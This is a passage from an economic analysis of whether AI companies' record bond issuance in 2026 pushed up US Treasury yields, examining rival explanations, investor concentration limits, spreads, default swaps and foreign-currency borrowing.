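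Yields kept rising after the announcement, by about 30 basis points at the 30-year maturity before the end of September. They might have risen further without it, but the buybacks clearly had less effect than whatever was pushing yields up.

Some investors may also have wanted a higher yield because they couldn't predict how much of the deficit the Treasury would fund with long-term bonds. This is the hardest of the rival explanations to support, because nobody seems to have estimated its effect and the one large surprise in August was a plan to take long bonds off the market, which should have lowered yields.

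### The case that AI borrowing matters a lot

On 17 August, Bloomberg ran a report with the unqualified headline that AI was driving up Treasury yields. The summary in the version carried by National Mortgage News, *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026), is more careful. It describes AI borrowing as "playing a growing role" because so much debt was straining the market's ability to absorb it, but that role could still be small.

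Mark (2026), in the market blog post *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher*, reports that Bank of America estimated the surge in technology companies' borrowing had added about 0.3 percentage points to the ten-year yield. Mark also reports that Nomura put this borrowing at 25% of the Treasury's bond issuance, five times as much as a year earlier. The post does not explain how either bank reached its figure.

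Nomura's 25% measures supply, not how far yields moved. It also depends on what counts as Treasury issuance. The government sells more than $4 trillion of notes and bonds a year, so a quarter of the amount sold by mid-August would be over $600 billion. That is almost as much as all the AI borrowers in the Fed's count had raised by October, so Nomura was more likely comparing technology debt with the Treasury's long-term bonds or with its net borrowing. On that reading, the figure is close to AMRO's one-fifth. The fivefold increase also overstates the growth in borrowing, because the companies did most of their 2025 borrowing after August.

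Bank of America's estimate would be the most useful number in the debate if Mark were consistent about what it measures. At the top of the post, Mark attributes the 0.3 points to AI borrowing, but further down attributes them to "the surge in corporate debt issuance, including AI borrowing", which is a much broader cause.

If the broader description is right, AI's share of the rise can be roughly estimated. Axios reported that companies had issued $1.36 trillion of investment-grade bonds through July, 27% more than a year earlier, or about $290 billion more. Borrowing by Alphabet, Amazon and Meta rose by about $207 billion by mid-August, from $12.5 billion at the same point in 2025, though some of that borrowing was in foreign currencies. These companies may therefore account for half to two-thirds of the surge, or 15 to 20 basis points of Bank of America's 30.

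Yardeni's argument for reverse crowding out also relies on foreign purchases. In the 12 months to August, private foreign investors bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds. This is consistent with corporate debt drawing money away from the government, but the figures cover all companies, not only those borrowing for AI, and identifying a shift would require a comparison with earlier years. These investors were also still net buyers of Treasuries.

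Jurrien Timmer, who directs global macro research at Fidelity Investments, observed that even Bessent had noticed reverse crowding out. Bessent had called much of the companies' borrowing "almost yield-agnostic", because they expect such high returns from AI that they hardly care what interest rate they pay.

Fed chair Kevin Warsh is the most senior supporter of the view. At his press conference on 16 September, when the ten-year yield had just reached 5%, a reporter asked him why it had risen. Warsh said that hyperscalers were raising funds and that "the competition for capital is real", which he thought "partly explains" the increase. Roytburg reports that he gave two other reasons, a stronger economy and the Iran war, and said the list wasn't complete.

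Warsh didn't mention the federal deficit, but he has said that an independent Fed should stay out of fiscal policy, so the omission is weak evidence of whether he thinks deficits matter. His remark is good evidence that the Fed takes the AI explanation seriously, but he didn't estimate the size of the effect. The remark would be true whether AI borrowing had added 5 or 50 basis points to yields.

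### The case that it is secondary

PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, made the most specific argument against a large AI effect. It used a model from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco to divide the ten-year yield into expected short-term rates and the term premium. The yield rose by 51 basis points between 27 February and 27 May. In the model, 38 of those came from expected short-term rates and 13 from the term premium.

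If AI bonds raise yields only by giving investors more interest-rate risk to hold, those 13 basis points are a rough ceiling on their effect in that period, since the figure also includes the effects of deficits and everything else that moves the term premium. This ceiling depends on the model's accuracy and applies only to the spring. The ten-year yield rose another 84 basis points between late May and its October peak, while the companies kept borrowing heavily.

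PIMCO adds that investors hadn't yet had to absorb an unusual amount of duration. The average duration of the main US bond indices was still well below its post-pandemic peak. By late May, hyperscalers had sold about $32 billion of 30-year bonds, more than 30% of investment-grade issuance at that maturity, but only about $21 billion of ten-year bonds, or 13%. PIMCO expects debt-funded AI investment to push up yields over several years, but thinks it was a poor explanation for a three-month jump.

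FT Alphaville, the Financial Times' markets blog, took a similar view on 24 September. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) summarises the blog's finding that the Treasury market is still growing faster than the corporate bond market, despite all the new corporate bonds. Many of those bonds only replaced old ones.

In the same analysis, hyperscalers seemed to account for about half of the change in gross duration supply from the year before, which supports the other side. But half of the change can be a small share of the total. For example, if the Treasury supplied $2.8 trillion of ten-year equivalents last year and $2.9 trillion this year, while hyperscalers went from $100 billion to $200 billion, hyperscalers would account for half of the increase but only about 6% of this year's total.

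Which of those percentages matters depends on what investors had priced in. If they fully expected another $2 trillion deficit, yields already reflected the government's borrowing, and the hyperscalers' extra borrowing was the surprise. This is the best reason to think that AI borrowing accounts for a larger share of the change in yields than of the debt. Even if it accounts for half of the increase, the effect is small because the increase itself is small.

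Wider spreads can draw some investors from Treasuries into AI bonds, which weakens MSCI's argument that such spreads make the bonds poorer substitutes. When Alphabet's spread rises from 60 to 120 basis points, a very cautious investor may decide that the bond no longer resembles a Treasury, but an insurer that mainly wants a long bond may now consider it a bargain. By Mark's figures, Alphabet's 30-year bonds yielded 6.4% in August, compared with 5.2% for 30-year Treasuries. Some investors will have sold Treasuries because that gap had become so wide.

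MSCI acknowledges that many funds track an index containing both Treasuries and corporate bonds, so the two compete directly in those funds whatever the spread. It also accepts that AI debt could be large enough to raise all yields even if investors don't treat the two as close substitutes. Its point that rising spreads could limit future borrowing is more convincing, but only if the companies care about the cost, which Bessent and TwentyFour both doubt.

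TwentyFour comes closest to a middle position. It describes hyperscaler supply as "a marginal negative technical" on top of larger problems: deficits that no politician is trying to reduce, persistent inflation, and doubts about the Fed's willingness to fight it.

Nearly everyone in this argument has some interest in the answer. PIMCO sells bond funds, and the same article tells investors that higher yields have made bonds more attractive, which is easier to believe if the rise is temporary. TwentyFour also sells bond funds, but it tells clients that a large recovery in long-term bonds is unlikely, a view that suits its business less well. Bank of America and Nomura trade Treasuries and earn fees from corporate bond sales. MSCI mainly sells indices and analysis. Bessent has to sell the government's debt, and he is better off if investors blame high yields on corporate borrowing rather than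 the deficit.

### What happened when AI shares fell

Shares in AI companies dropped sharply in the first week of November, after the midterm elections raised fears of tighter rules on data centres. Brooks (2026) treats the week as a natural experiment in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. If AI borrowing had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should have fallen when investors began to doubt that the companies could build so much.

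Brooks looks at the ten-year rate starting ten years from now, which investors can work out from today's bond prices. If the ten-year yield is 4.9% and the 20-year is 5.3%, this forward rate is about 5.7%, because the two decades have to average 5.3%. It is useful because the Fed's actions over the next year or two barely affect it. During the sell-off, two-year and ten-year yields fell but the forward rate didn't. Brooks concludes that investors want extra yield because they worry about government debt.

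Brooks also points out that companies as a group are not overspending their incomes nearly as much as they did during the technology boom around 2000, while the government is borrowing heavily by historical standards.

The test is clever but has a serious gap, because share prices can fall without borrowing falling. One reader replied that share prices have little to do with the cost of AI debt, and that long-term yields would stay high as long as the companies kept borrowing. No hyperscaler cancelled its bond sales that week. A crash in AI shares could also reduce the government's tax revenue, which would widen the deficit and push the forward rate up. The rate might then stay level even if expected AI borrowing had fallen.

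In the week to 16 October, the Nasdaq-100 index of mostly technology shares fell by 5.5% and the ten-year yield fell from 5.24% to 5.09%, according to EconoTimes' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls 15 Basis Points as Nasdaq-100 Slides 5.5%* (2026). This doesn't show that AI borrowing had been keeping yields high, because investors often buy Treasuries for safety when shares fall, and some funds were closing bets against Treasuries.

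### Swap spreads and Treasury auctions

De Vere and colleagues at the Dallas Fed looked for signs of AI borrowing in the relationship between Treasuries and swaps. They measured how strongly two gaps respond when the ten-year term premium rises: the 30-year Treasury yield minus the ten-year Treasury yield, and the 30-year Treasury yield minus the 30-year swap rate. Extra government debt should widen both gaps, while AI borrowing, particularly through swaps, should widen only the first.

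They repeated the exercise with three estimates of the term premium. With all three, the gap between 30-year and ten-year Treasuries had become more sensitive to the term premium. The gap between Treasuries and swaps had become less sensitive with two of the estimates and slightly more sensitive with the third. AI borrowing should produce roughly this pattern.

AI companies' demand for swaps isn't the only possible reason Treasury yields fell relative to swap rates. In late 2025 US regulators relaxed a capital rule that had made it expensive for the largest banks to hold Treasuries. That change has the same effect, and investors had expected it for months. The study came out in February, before nearly all of the year's rise in yields, and it doesn't estimate how many basis points AI borrowing added. It is reasonable evidence that AI companies' demand for swaps was large enough to notice,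 but it is weak evidence about the following ten months.

Treasury auctions provide more recent evidence. Before each auction, dealers trade the new bond at the yield they expect it to pay. If the auction yield is higher, the auction is said to have a tail, which means demand was weaker than dealers expected. BNY, which holds securities for large investors, found that 30-year auctions drew strong demand early in 2026 but have had tails since April. It also found that the bid-to-cover ratio, the value of bids divided by the value of bonds for sale, had slipped for 20- and 30-year bonds. Orders for hyperscaler bonds stayed high relative to the amounts on offer, except in one Amazon deal.

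The two ratios measure different things, so the contrast between them doesn't by itself show that investors are turning from Treasuries to AI debt. Fund managers who expect to receive only part of their order in a popular corporate deal often ask for more than they want. At Treasury auctions, the primary dealers have to bid whether or not they want the bonds. BNY warns against comparing the ratios directly and says that bid-to-cover remains within its historical range.

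The timing of the tails doesn't point to AI borrowing in particular either. They began in April, soon after the war started and while investors were giving up on Fed rate cuts. A dealer who expects volatile yields will bid less for a 30-year bond regardless of who else is borrowing.

The Swiss bank Julius Baer reads the auctions more favourably, seeing no sign that investors are struggling to absorb the supply, Pound Sterling Live reports. This is largely compatible with BNY's finding. The government is selling all its bonds to plenty of bidders but paying slightly more than dealers expect, with a typical tail of only a basis point or two. These results are consistent with extra supply raising yields slightly, and they would be worse if investors were refusing to buy.

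### A rough estimate

Research on the Fed's bond purchases offers another way to estimate how much AI debt raises yields. When the Fed buys bonds, investors are left holding less interest-rate risk. When AI companies issue bonds, investors hold more, so yields should respond with the same sensitivity in the opposite direction. AMRO's figure of 3.8 basis points is for announcement days, and the effects of single deals can't be added up to get a total for the year.

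A back-of-envelope estimate can start from the Fed's bond purchases between 2008 and 2010, which were worth about 12% of US GDP. They lowered the ten-year yield by 25 to 30 basis points according to Vayanos and Vila's model, and by 91 according to the study of the Fed's announcements that Greenwood and colleagues cite. Many of the bonds were mortgage securities with fairly short durations, so we assume that a dollar of purchases carried half the interest-rate risk of a dollar of ten-year Treasuries. On that assumption, the Fed removed the equivalent of ten-year Treasuries worth about 6% of GDP from the market.

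US GDP is now about $31 trillion, so 6% of it is about $1.9 trillion. Dividing the two estimates by that amount gives 1.5 and 4.9 basis points per $100 billion of ten-year equivalents. Those figures may be too high because the Treasury market has roughly doubled relative to GDP since 2009, which makes $100 billion a smaller addition to it. Scaling by the size of the Treasury market instead of GDP cuts both figures in half.

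AI companies' bonds supplied about $440 billion of ten-year equivalents by late November. If borrowers also kept using swaps at the pace the Dallas Fed heard about in late 2025, the total is about $640 billion.

| Source of the sensitivity | Scaled by | Basis points per $100bn | Effect of bonds only | Effect of bonds and swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vayanos and Vila | Treasury market | 0.7 | 3 | 5 |
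| Vayanos and Vila | GDP | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Fed announcements, 2008–2010 | Treasury market | 2.4 | 11 | 15 |
| Fed announcements, 2008–2010 | GDP | 4.9 | 22 | 31 |

The average estimate is that AI borrowing added about 10 basis points to yields through bonds alone and 15 with swaps included, or between a tenth and a sixth of the 90 basis point rise. The highest estimate is about a third. Bank of America's estimate of 30 basis points covers all corporate borrowing, and AI's share of that seems to be 15 to 20, which is close to the average.

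The true figure could be lower or higher because yields also reflect the borrowing investors expect. By February Wall Street already expected $300 billion of AI bonds in 2026, so yields at the end of 2025 may have reflected some of them, which would lower the figure. On the other hand, investors learned in 2026 that the borrowing would probably continue for several more years. If they now expect two more years like this one and prices already reflect that, the effect could be two or three times as large.

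Other companies have sold fewer 30-year bonds than usual, which offsets some of the AI supply. The Fed's announcements probably also changed expectations about short-term rates, so the figures in the bottom two rows of the table are likely too high.

The estimate leaves out how the AI companies' spending affects yields. Warsh cited strong capital investment as one sign of a stronger economy, which gives the Fed a reason to raise rates. Some of the rise that PIMCO attributes to the Fed may therefore be an effect of AI spending. If that spending explains just one of the quarter-point increases that investors came to expect, and they think the higher rate will last five years, it adds about 12 basis points to the ten-year yield, about as much as the debt itself adds.

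## Who buys the bonds, and are they near their limits?

Insurers, pension funds, index funds and active fund managers buy most of the hyperscalers' bonds. In November 2026 they were still ordering several times as much debt as the companies offered, but they wanted far higher spreads than in the spring. Some seem to be nearing their limits on how much debt they can hold from particular companies. That may be one reason Microsoft could borrow for 30 years at less than half the spread that Meta paid a few days later.

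### The buyers and their limits

A life insurer that promises customers 5.5% a year for decades has to earn more than that. In late October a 30-year Treasury yielded about 5.3%, too little to cover the promise, while a new 30-year Microsoft bond yielded 6.25%. Insurers and pension funds therefore care about total yield as well as long duration.

They usually cap how much they own of any one company's debt. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of bonds and a cap of 1%. After buying $250 million of bonds in each of four Amazon deals, it can't buy any in the fifth, however cheap they are. Long bonds make the problem worse because a 30-year bond can use up room under the cap until 2056, while a five-year note frees up that room when Amazon repays it. This helps explain why credit strategists complained to Baird-Remba in October that several years of AI issuance would strain portfolios.

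Duration also limits how many long-term bonds an insurer can hold. Once its bonds are as sensitive to interest rates as its obligations to policyholders, extra 30-year bonds would expose it to losses if rates rose. It can still buy Meta's bonds, but it has to sell another long-duration asset, often a Treasury.

An index fund has to own roughly what its index contains. If a $25 billion issue joins an index worth $10 trillion, a $100 billion fund that tracks the index buys about $250 million of it, whatever the price. The more a company borrows, the more index funds lend to it. But unless savers put new money into the fund, it pays for those bonds by selling a little of everything else. An index fund therefore never reaches a point where it has to stop adding Amazon debt, but its selling shifts some of the pressure to other borrowers.

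Active managers can choose which bonds to buy, and PIMCO finds that high total yields have drawn many of them into long corporate bonds. But their clients compare them with an index, so a manager who dislikes AI debt usually owns less of it than the index does rather than none. TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026), a July analysis by a technology research firm, points out that the technology share of a portfolio can now noticeably affect a fund's results. Managers also face limits on how much they can invest in a single company. For example, a US mutual fund that calls itself diversified must, for three-quarters of its portfolio, keep its holdings in any one company to 5% of its assets or less.

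Sector caps work less well, because AI debt is spread across several sectors. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Can the bond market digest AI hyperscaler supply?* cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI-related companies are already the largest group in the US investment-grade index, counting the utilities and industrial firms that help build data centres. A fund can therefore stay below its technology cap and still depend heavily on AI. In *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*, a September article in Chief Investment Officer magazine, Matt Brill of the fund manager Invesco said that banks, utilities and industrial companies all benefit from the boom, and that nobody really knows how creditworthy they would be without it.

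### How a company sells billions of bonds in a day

On the morning of a sale, the company's banks tell investors roughly what spread to expect, a figure traders call price talk. For Meta's sale on 3 November, the banks began with about 2.5 percentage points over Treasuries for the 30-year bond, according to figures in JRJ's *Meta plans $15 billion bond sale* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fund managers reply with orders, which the banks add up in an order book. A manager can attach a condition, such as "$100 million, but only at 2.3 points or more".

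If the book is large, the banks lower the spread, and some managers drop out. Meta's banks lowered it to 2.2 points. In the afternoon the company settles the size and the spread, and the banks decide how many bonds each investor gets. They tend to favour investors they think will keep the bonds.

Reporters usually judge a deal by its coverage, the ratio of orders to bonds sold. Coverage is easy to misread because fund managers often ask for more bonds than they want. Suppose managers want $25 billion of bonds in total, but each expects to receive only a third of their order and so asks for three times what they want. A $25 billion deal then attracts $75 billion of orders. If managers later expect their orders to be filled in full, they stop inflating them, and coverage falls from 3 times to 1 time even though they want the same amount of bonds.

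Orders from the banks arranging a sale can also inflate the coverage figure. Early orders for Alphabet's first Hong Kong dollar bonds on 12 November passed HK$24 billion, three times the minimum size of HK$8 billion. AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) reports that HK$12.78 billion of this came from banks managing the sale. Without those orders, coverage falls from 3 times the minimum size to about 1.4. In the Singapore dollar sale on the same day, it falls from 1.7 to 1.1.

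Some of those orders were probably genuine, since banks do buy bonds as investments, but the banks also had a reason to make the deal look popular. Alphabet still cut the yields on the Hong Kong dollar bonds by 25 to 30 basis points from the first guidance, according to the final terms in EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026).

### Amazon's deals in March and July

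Amazon raised $37 billion in March in its largest dollar bond sale, which drew about $119 billion of orders, or 3.2 times the amount sold. In July it sold another $25 billion. Orders peaked at $62 billion, but investors withdrew a third of them when the banks lowered the spread, leaving almost $41 billion, or 1.6 times the amount sold. GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* described this as the clearest sign yet that the borrowing boom had become more restrained.

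The price supports that view. TwentyFour Asset Management found that Amazon's concession was 12 to 22 basis points, depending on the maturity, compared with an average of 4 for investment-grade deals in 2026. Orders were about 20% higher for the five-year bonds than for the 30-year ones, according to TrendForce. Still, an extra 17 basis points on $25 billion adds about $43 million a year in interest, which is very little for Amazon. This was also a single deal in July, a quiet month.

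Some investors told GlobalCapital they were willing to wait for cheaper bonds because they knew the hyperscalers would return to borrow more. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, made a similar argument in Chief Investment Officer. Like Bessent, he suspects the companies hardly care what interest rate they pay, so a bond that looks cheap today may be cheaper later.

A small rise in spreads is enough to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose a 30-year bond pays 1.5 percentage points more than a Treasury and has a duration of 13. An investor who holds Treasuries for three months instead gives up a little under 0.4% of the bond's price in extra interest, and breaks even if the spread on the next deal is 3 basis points higher. Each buyer who waits makes today's deal harder to sell, which tends to raise spreads and make waiting profitable.

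Investors who buy too early could lose money if spreads then widen. The 30-year bond Meta sold in November had a spread almost 0.9 percentage points higher than the one it sold in April. A widening of that size reduces the price of a 30-year bond by about a tenth relative to Treasuries.

### Orders recovered in the autumn, at a higher price

Order books filled up again from September. In the table below, the figures for Amazon's first sterling bond sale come from Sunil's *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (2026) and Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026). The Microsoft figures come from Atkins's *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (2026) and Söderlund's *Storslam för Microsoft* (2026), a Swedish report. The figures for Meta's euro deal come from Rijo's *Meta borrows €9bn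 in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Company | Amount sold | Orders | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Amazon | $37bn | About $119bn (final) | 3.2 |
| April | Meta | $25bn | $96bn (peak) | 3.8 |
| July | Amazon | $25bn | $62bn (peak), about $41bn (final) | 2.5, then 1.6 |
| September | Amazon | £4.25bn | Over £12bn | At least 2.8 |
| October | Microsoft | $25bn | Over $100bn | Over 4 |
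| November | Meta | $15bn | $58bn (peak) | 3.9 |
| November | Meta | €9bn | €53bn | 5.9 |

Meta's two dollar deals are the most useful comparison. The November deal was $10 billion smaller than the April one and its 30-year spread was almost 0.9 points higher, but peak coverage was practically the same, so coverage alone does not show the change.

Meta's euro deal is an even clearer case. It drew €53 billion of orders, more than any earlier European corporate bond, but Meta offered a clearly higher risk premium than its peers, according to the Chinese report *Meta's first euro bond draws record €53 billion of orders* (East Money, 2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, sees the higher premium as a sign of deeper worry about how companies will fund AI. The record was partly a result of the generous price, since investors will order a great deal of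 almost any bond if it is cheap enough.

Microsoft's October bond sale was its first US investment-grade deal since 2017. It included bonds of up to 40 years, so Microsoft has now joined the other hyperscalers in issuing long-term debt. Its 30-year bond had a spread of 95 basis points, compared with 220 for Meta's. Its ten-year bond had a spread of 65 basis points, down from the 85 it paid in 2017.

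A difference of 125 basis points is a lot for two companies with such good ratings. Microsoft has the top rating, AAA, and Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026) reports that Moody's rated Meta's new bonds Aa3, only three steps lower. One explanation is that most funds had plenty of room for Microsoft's debt after nine years without a new US deal. Another is that investors think Meta is riskier than its rating implies. TrendForce lists Meta's rising capital spending, off-balance-sheet financing and pressure on future cash flow as concerns. It is unclear from these deals which explanation matters more, because Microsoft had both the best rating and the most unused room.

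Oracle, whose credit rating is near the bottom of investment grade, had to pay the most to borrow. On 2 November it priced $10 billion of notes at interest rates from 7% to 8.65%, alongside about $10 billion of new shares, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). East Money's *Oracle completes pricing of $10 billion of notes* (2026) reports that the longest notes run to 2046, whereas Oracle had earlier sold bonds due in 2066. Oracle may have chosen shorter debt to avoid locking in such a high rate, or investors may not have wanted to lend to it for 40 years. It still found buyers at yields above 8%, the level at which bank analysts had expected data-centre bonds to become hard to sell.

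In December Amazon tried a different group of buyers. Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026) describes a private sale of convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares under certain conditions. The notes pay 0.75% a year and mature in January 2030. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*, the conversion price is 30% above Amazon's share price on the day of the sale. Investors accept the low interest because they profit if the shares rise by more than 30%.

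Microsoft had paid 5.2% on five-year notes a month earlier. If ordinary notes would have cost Amazon about the same, the convertible saves it roughly $580 million a year in interest. But Amazon plans to spend $1.39 billion, or about $445 million a year until the notes mature, on contracts that limit the dilution of existing shareholders, so the cash saving is much smaller than the 0.75% interest rate suggests. A deal like this adds hardly any competition for long Treasuries, because the notes last only about three years.

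### Spreads by company and maturity

In July the average US investment-grade spread was only 76 basis points, 4 above its ten-year low, according to TwentyFour Asset Management. But in one week that month, spreads on ten-year bonds rose 12 basis points for Alphabet and 16 for Meta, while the investment-grade average rose 2, according to TrendForce. Queen called it "a tale of two markets". He had seen hyperscaler-type companies rated AA or A trade at the spreads of companies rated BBB or even BB, which is below investment grade.

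These spreads weaken Yardeni's August argument, which relied on AI companies' spreads having barely widened. By November, investors were charging Meta and Oracle a lot more relative to Treasuries, so at least part of the pressure from AI borrowing was falling on the companies themselves.

PIMCO measures how much more spread investors demand on a company's 30-year bond than on its ten-year bond, and averages this gap across companies. By late May the gap had grown for hyperscalers and diverged from the gap for other non-financial companies. PIMCO attributes this to hyperscalers having sold so many 30-year bonds.

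TrendForce instead emphasises uncertainty. Buyers of five-year bonds mainly have to judge whether Amazon will have enough cash for the next few years, while buyers of 40-year bonds have to guess which companies will still profit from AI in the 2060s, long after today's chips are obsolete.

The autumn deals suggest that supply is only part of the explanation. Microsoft's spread rose by 50 basis points, from 45 at five years to 95 at 30 years. Meta's rose by about 110, from about 110 on its notes due in 2031 to 220 at 30 years. The first Meta figure is an estimate, based on the 5.85% it paid and assuming that the five-year Treasury yield had hardly changed since Microsoft's sale. Both companies had just sold the same investors large deals that included long bonds. Meta had many more long bonds outstanding, which can explain some of its steeper rise, but investors also seem less sure about Meta's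 distant future than about Microsoft's.

### Default insurance and the banks' limits

Investors can also insure hyperscaler debt with a credit default swap (CDS), which pays out if the company defaults. In late October, this insurance cost about 116 basis points a year for Meta and 275 for Oracle, according to Bloomberg figures in InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Microsoft enters the bond market for the first time in nine years* (2026). At that rate, insuring $10 million of Oracle debt cost about $275,000 a year.

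If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, those prices imply a 20% chance that Oracle defaults within five years and a 9% chance for Meta. These are not realistic forecasts, since historically well under 1% of companies with Meta's rating have defaulted within five years. Most of the price pays the seller for taking an unpleasant risk, and the price rises when many people want insurance at once.

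In October, many investors wanted credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026) reported that the cost of insuring US technology debt had reached record levels, with particular stress around data centres that depend on future revenue. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* described a surge in trading, and DiMauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, named Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, among the companies investors wanted protection from. But St. Clair (2026), in *AI has taken over the CDS market*, finds that only a few companies account for the increase in volume. The increase is therefore poor evidence of wider worry about corporate debt.

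Banks are natural buyers of this insurance. They lend to data-centre developers, promise temporary loans before bond sales and take the other side of borrowers' interest-rate swaps. International rules limit a bank's exposure to any one company, or group of connected companies, to 25% of its core capital, and banks usually set much lower limits of their own.

Suppose a bank will risk at most $5 billion on Oracle and has already lent that much to developers who depend on Oracle's rent. Another developer with the same tenant wants to borrow $1 billion and offers to pay 2.25 percentage points over the bank's own cost of funds. The bank can buy $1 billion of credit default swaps (CDS) on Oracle, and the seller of this insurance would bear most of the loss if Oracle failed. The protection is imperfect because the developer could fail even if Oracle didn't. At 275 basis points (2.75%), the insurance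 costs $27.5 million a year, but the bank's margin on the loan is only $22.5 million. The bank has to charge more, sell part of the loan or turn the developer away.

Expensive insurance can therefore stop a new deal even if a bank isn't worried about Oracle. Banks also push up the price of this insurance when they buy it, which makes the next deal harder to insure.

Barclays wants to insure more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt, according to Claims Journal's *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026). This can free up room at the bank, but insurers are already large buyers of hyperscaler bonds. If an insurer counts the protection it sells and the bonds it holds towards the same limit, each dollar of protection reduces the amount of bonds it can hold by a dollar.

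Torsten Slok of Apollo thinks the rise in hyperscalers' CDS prices reflects real doubts about the companies. In September he pointed out that CDS prices for banks, the largest group of corporate borrowers, had stayed steady, and concluded that investors were reassessing "hyperscaler credit fundamentals" (Chief Investment Officer quotes his post). This is good evidence against general trouble in the CDS market, but it doesn't rule out an effect from lenders with too much exposure to hyperscalers, because banks' own borrowing hadn't surged in the same way.

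Meta's bond spreads give Slok some support. If hedging had inflated only the price of CDS, Meta's CDS should have cost much more than the spread on its bonds. In the autumn the two were nearly the same, at 116 basis points for the CDS and about 110 for the five-year notes. The match isn't conclusive, because traders who sell CDS can hedge by selling bonds, which spreads the pressure to the bond market.

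### Why borrow in euros, sterling, francs and yen?

Non-US-dollar bonds made up 33% of hyperscalers' issuance in 2026 before Amazon's July deal, up from 14% in 2025, according to TwentyFour Asset Management. In June Amazon sold C$14 billion of bonds, the largest Canadian dollar deal ever, breaking a record Alphabet had set a month before (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*).

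Interest rates are often lower abroad, but a company loses most of the saving if it converts the debt into dollars. If Amazon borrows euros at 4% and uses a currency swap to do this, the swap costs roughly the difference between euro and dollar interest rates. Giulio Baratta of the bank BNP Paribas, which worked on the Alphabet and Amazon deals, says the companies mainly keep the money in the currency they raise, according to Reuters' *AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets* (2026). They pay less interest and can use income from European customers to repay European debt.

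Bonds sold in foreign currencies also reach investors who still have room for these companies' debt. A Dutch pension fund that needs euro assets to match the pensions it owes, for example, may own none of Alphabet's dollar bonds. PIMCO thinks the companies sell very long bonds in euros and Swiss francs, currencies in which companies rarely borrow for so long, largely to avoid filling dollar portfolios with the same few issuers. Nicolas Forest, chief investment officer of the fund manager Candriam, told Reuters that he bought the euro bonds to get more exposure to technology, which is scarce in European bond indices.

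In August four European Central Bank economists published *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed account of how hyperscaler borrowing affects the euro market. The paper puts outstanding hyperscaler bonds at about €40 billion, slightly more than 1% of the main euro corporate indices. Their share of new euro bonds from non-financial companies was much larger, at nearly 10%. Hyperscaler bonds also accounted for 15% of the increase in domestic holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March, with strong demand from insurers and pension funds.

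Duquerroy and colleagues find little crowding out so far. Order coverage for hyperscaler deals began to fall after midyear, and investors wanted higher spreads at every maturity. Order coverage for euro-area companies stayed strong and their spreads were stable, although some reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same days as the hyperscalers. Duquerroy and colleagues also saw no effect on euro-area government yields, which they attribute to the smaller amount of hyperscaler debt and to resilient government bond markets.

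They describe three ways that could change:

- A flood of new bonds could force hyperscalers and companies with similar ratings to pay more, especially if investors expect further sales.
- Investors could sell the bonds of unrelated companies to make room.
- Index funds could have to buy more hyperscaler debt as its weight grows, and sell other bonds to pay for it.

The study's data end on 20 August, and hyperscalers have sold many more bonds since then. In the first week of November alone, Meta sold €9 billion and Alphabet sold €6 billion, together more than a third of the €40 billion in the study's data.

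### Saturation or diversification?

The hyperscalers' borrowing abroad could mean that dollar investors don't want much more of their debt. Bankers describe it as diversification. John Servidea of JPMorgan told Reuters that raising money abroad lets the companies wait longer between dollar deals. But waiting is only worth doing if frequent dollar deals are getting expensive, so his explanation is partly consistent with dollar investors nearing their limit.

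The timing of the spring deals suggests that the companies borrowed in other currencies to diversify their funding. Amazon sold €14.5 billion of bonds in the same week as its $37 billion dollar deal, for which investors had ordered more than three times the amount on offer. Alphabet had sold its 100-year sterling bond a month earlier. Neither company was short of dollar buyers. Large European companies with global businesses also borrow in several currencies, as Duquerroy and colleagues point out.

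The evidence that buyers are near their limits is stronger after July. When orders for its dollar bonds disappointed, Amazon said it was largely finished issuing dollar debt for the year. It then borrowed in sterling, and in December it returned to dollars with convertible notes, which it sold to a different kind of investor. Alphabet moved on to Hong Kong and Singapore, where early demand depended heavily on the banks arranging the deals.

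But dollar investors evidently still had money for AI debt as a whole, since they bought $25 billion of bonds from Microsoft and $15 billion from Meta within a week. Demand for more bonds from the most frequent borrowers, however, had become scarce at the spreads those companies paid in the spring. The companies probably started borrowing abroad so early simply to diversify their funding, and the rising cost of dollar deals gives them a growing reason to continue.

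A better test would be to compare the cost of each foreign bond, after swapping it into dollars, with the cost of a new dollar bond. If the foreign bond costs about the same or less, the company has found a good deal or a wider group of lenders. If it clearly costs more, the company is paying extra to avoid borrowing from dollar investors. In June, Reuters described foreign borrowing costs as similar to those in dollars or in some cases lower, which suggests that the companies weren't yet paying extra.

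## Could holders sell AI bonds in a downturn?

Investors could still sell hyperscaler bonds in November 2026, when AI shares fell sharply. But that month was a mild test, because Treasury yields were well below their October peak and most holders of investment-grade bonds had made money since then. Selling would be much harder if bond funds were losing money, since dealers hold small inventories of corporate bonds and the Fed seems unlikely to buy them.

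### How corporate bonds change hands

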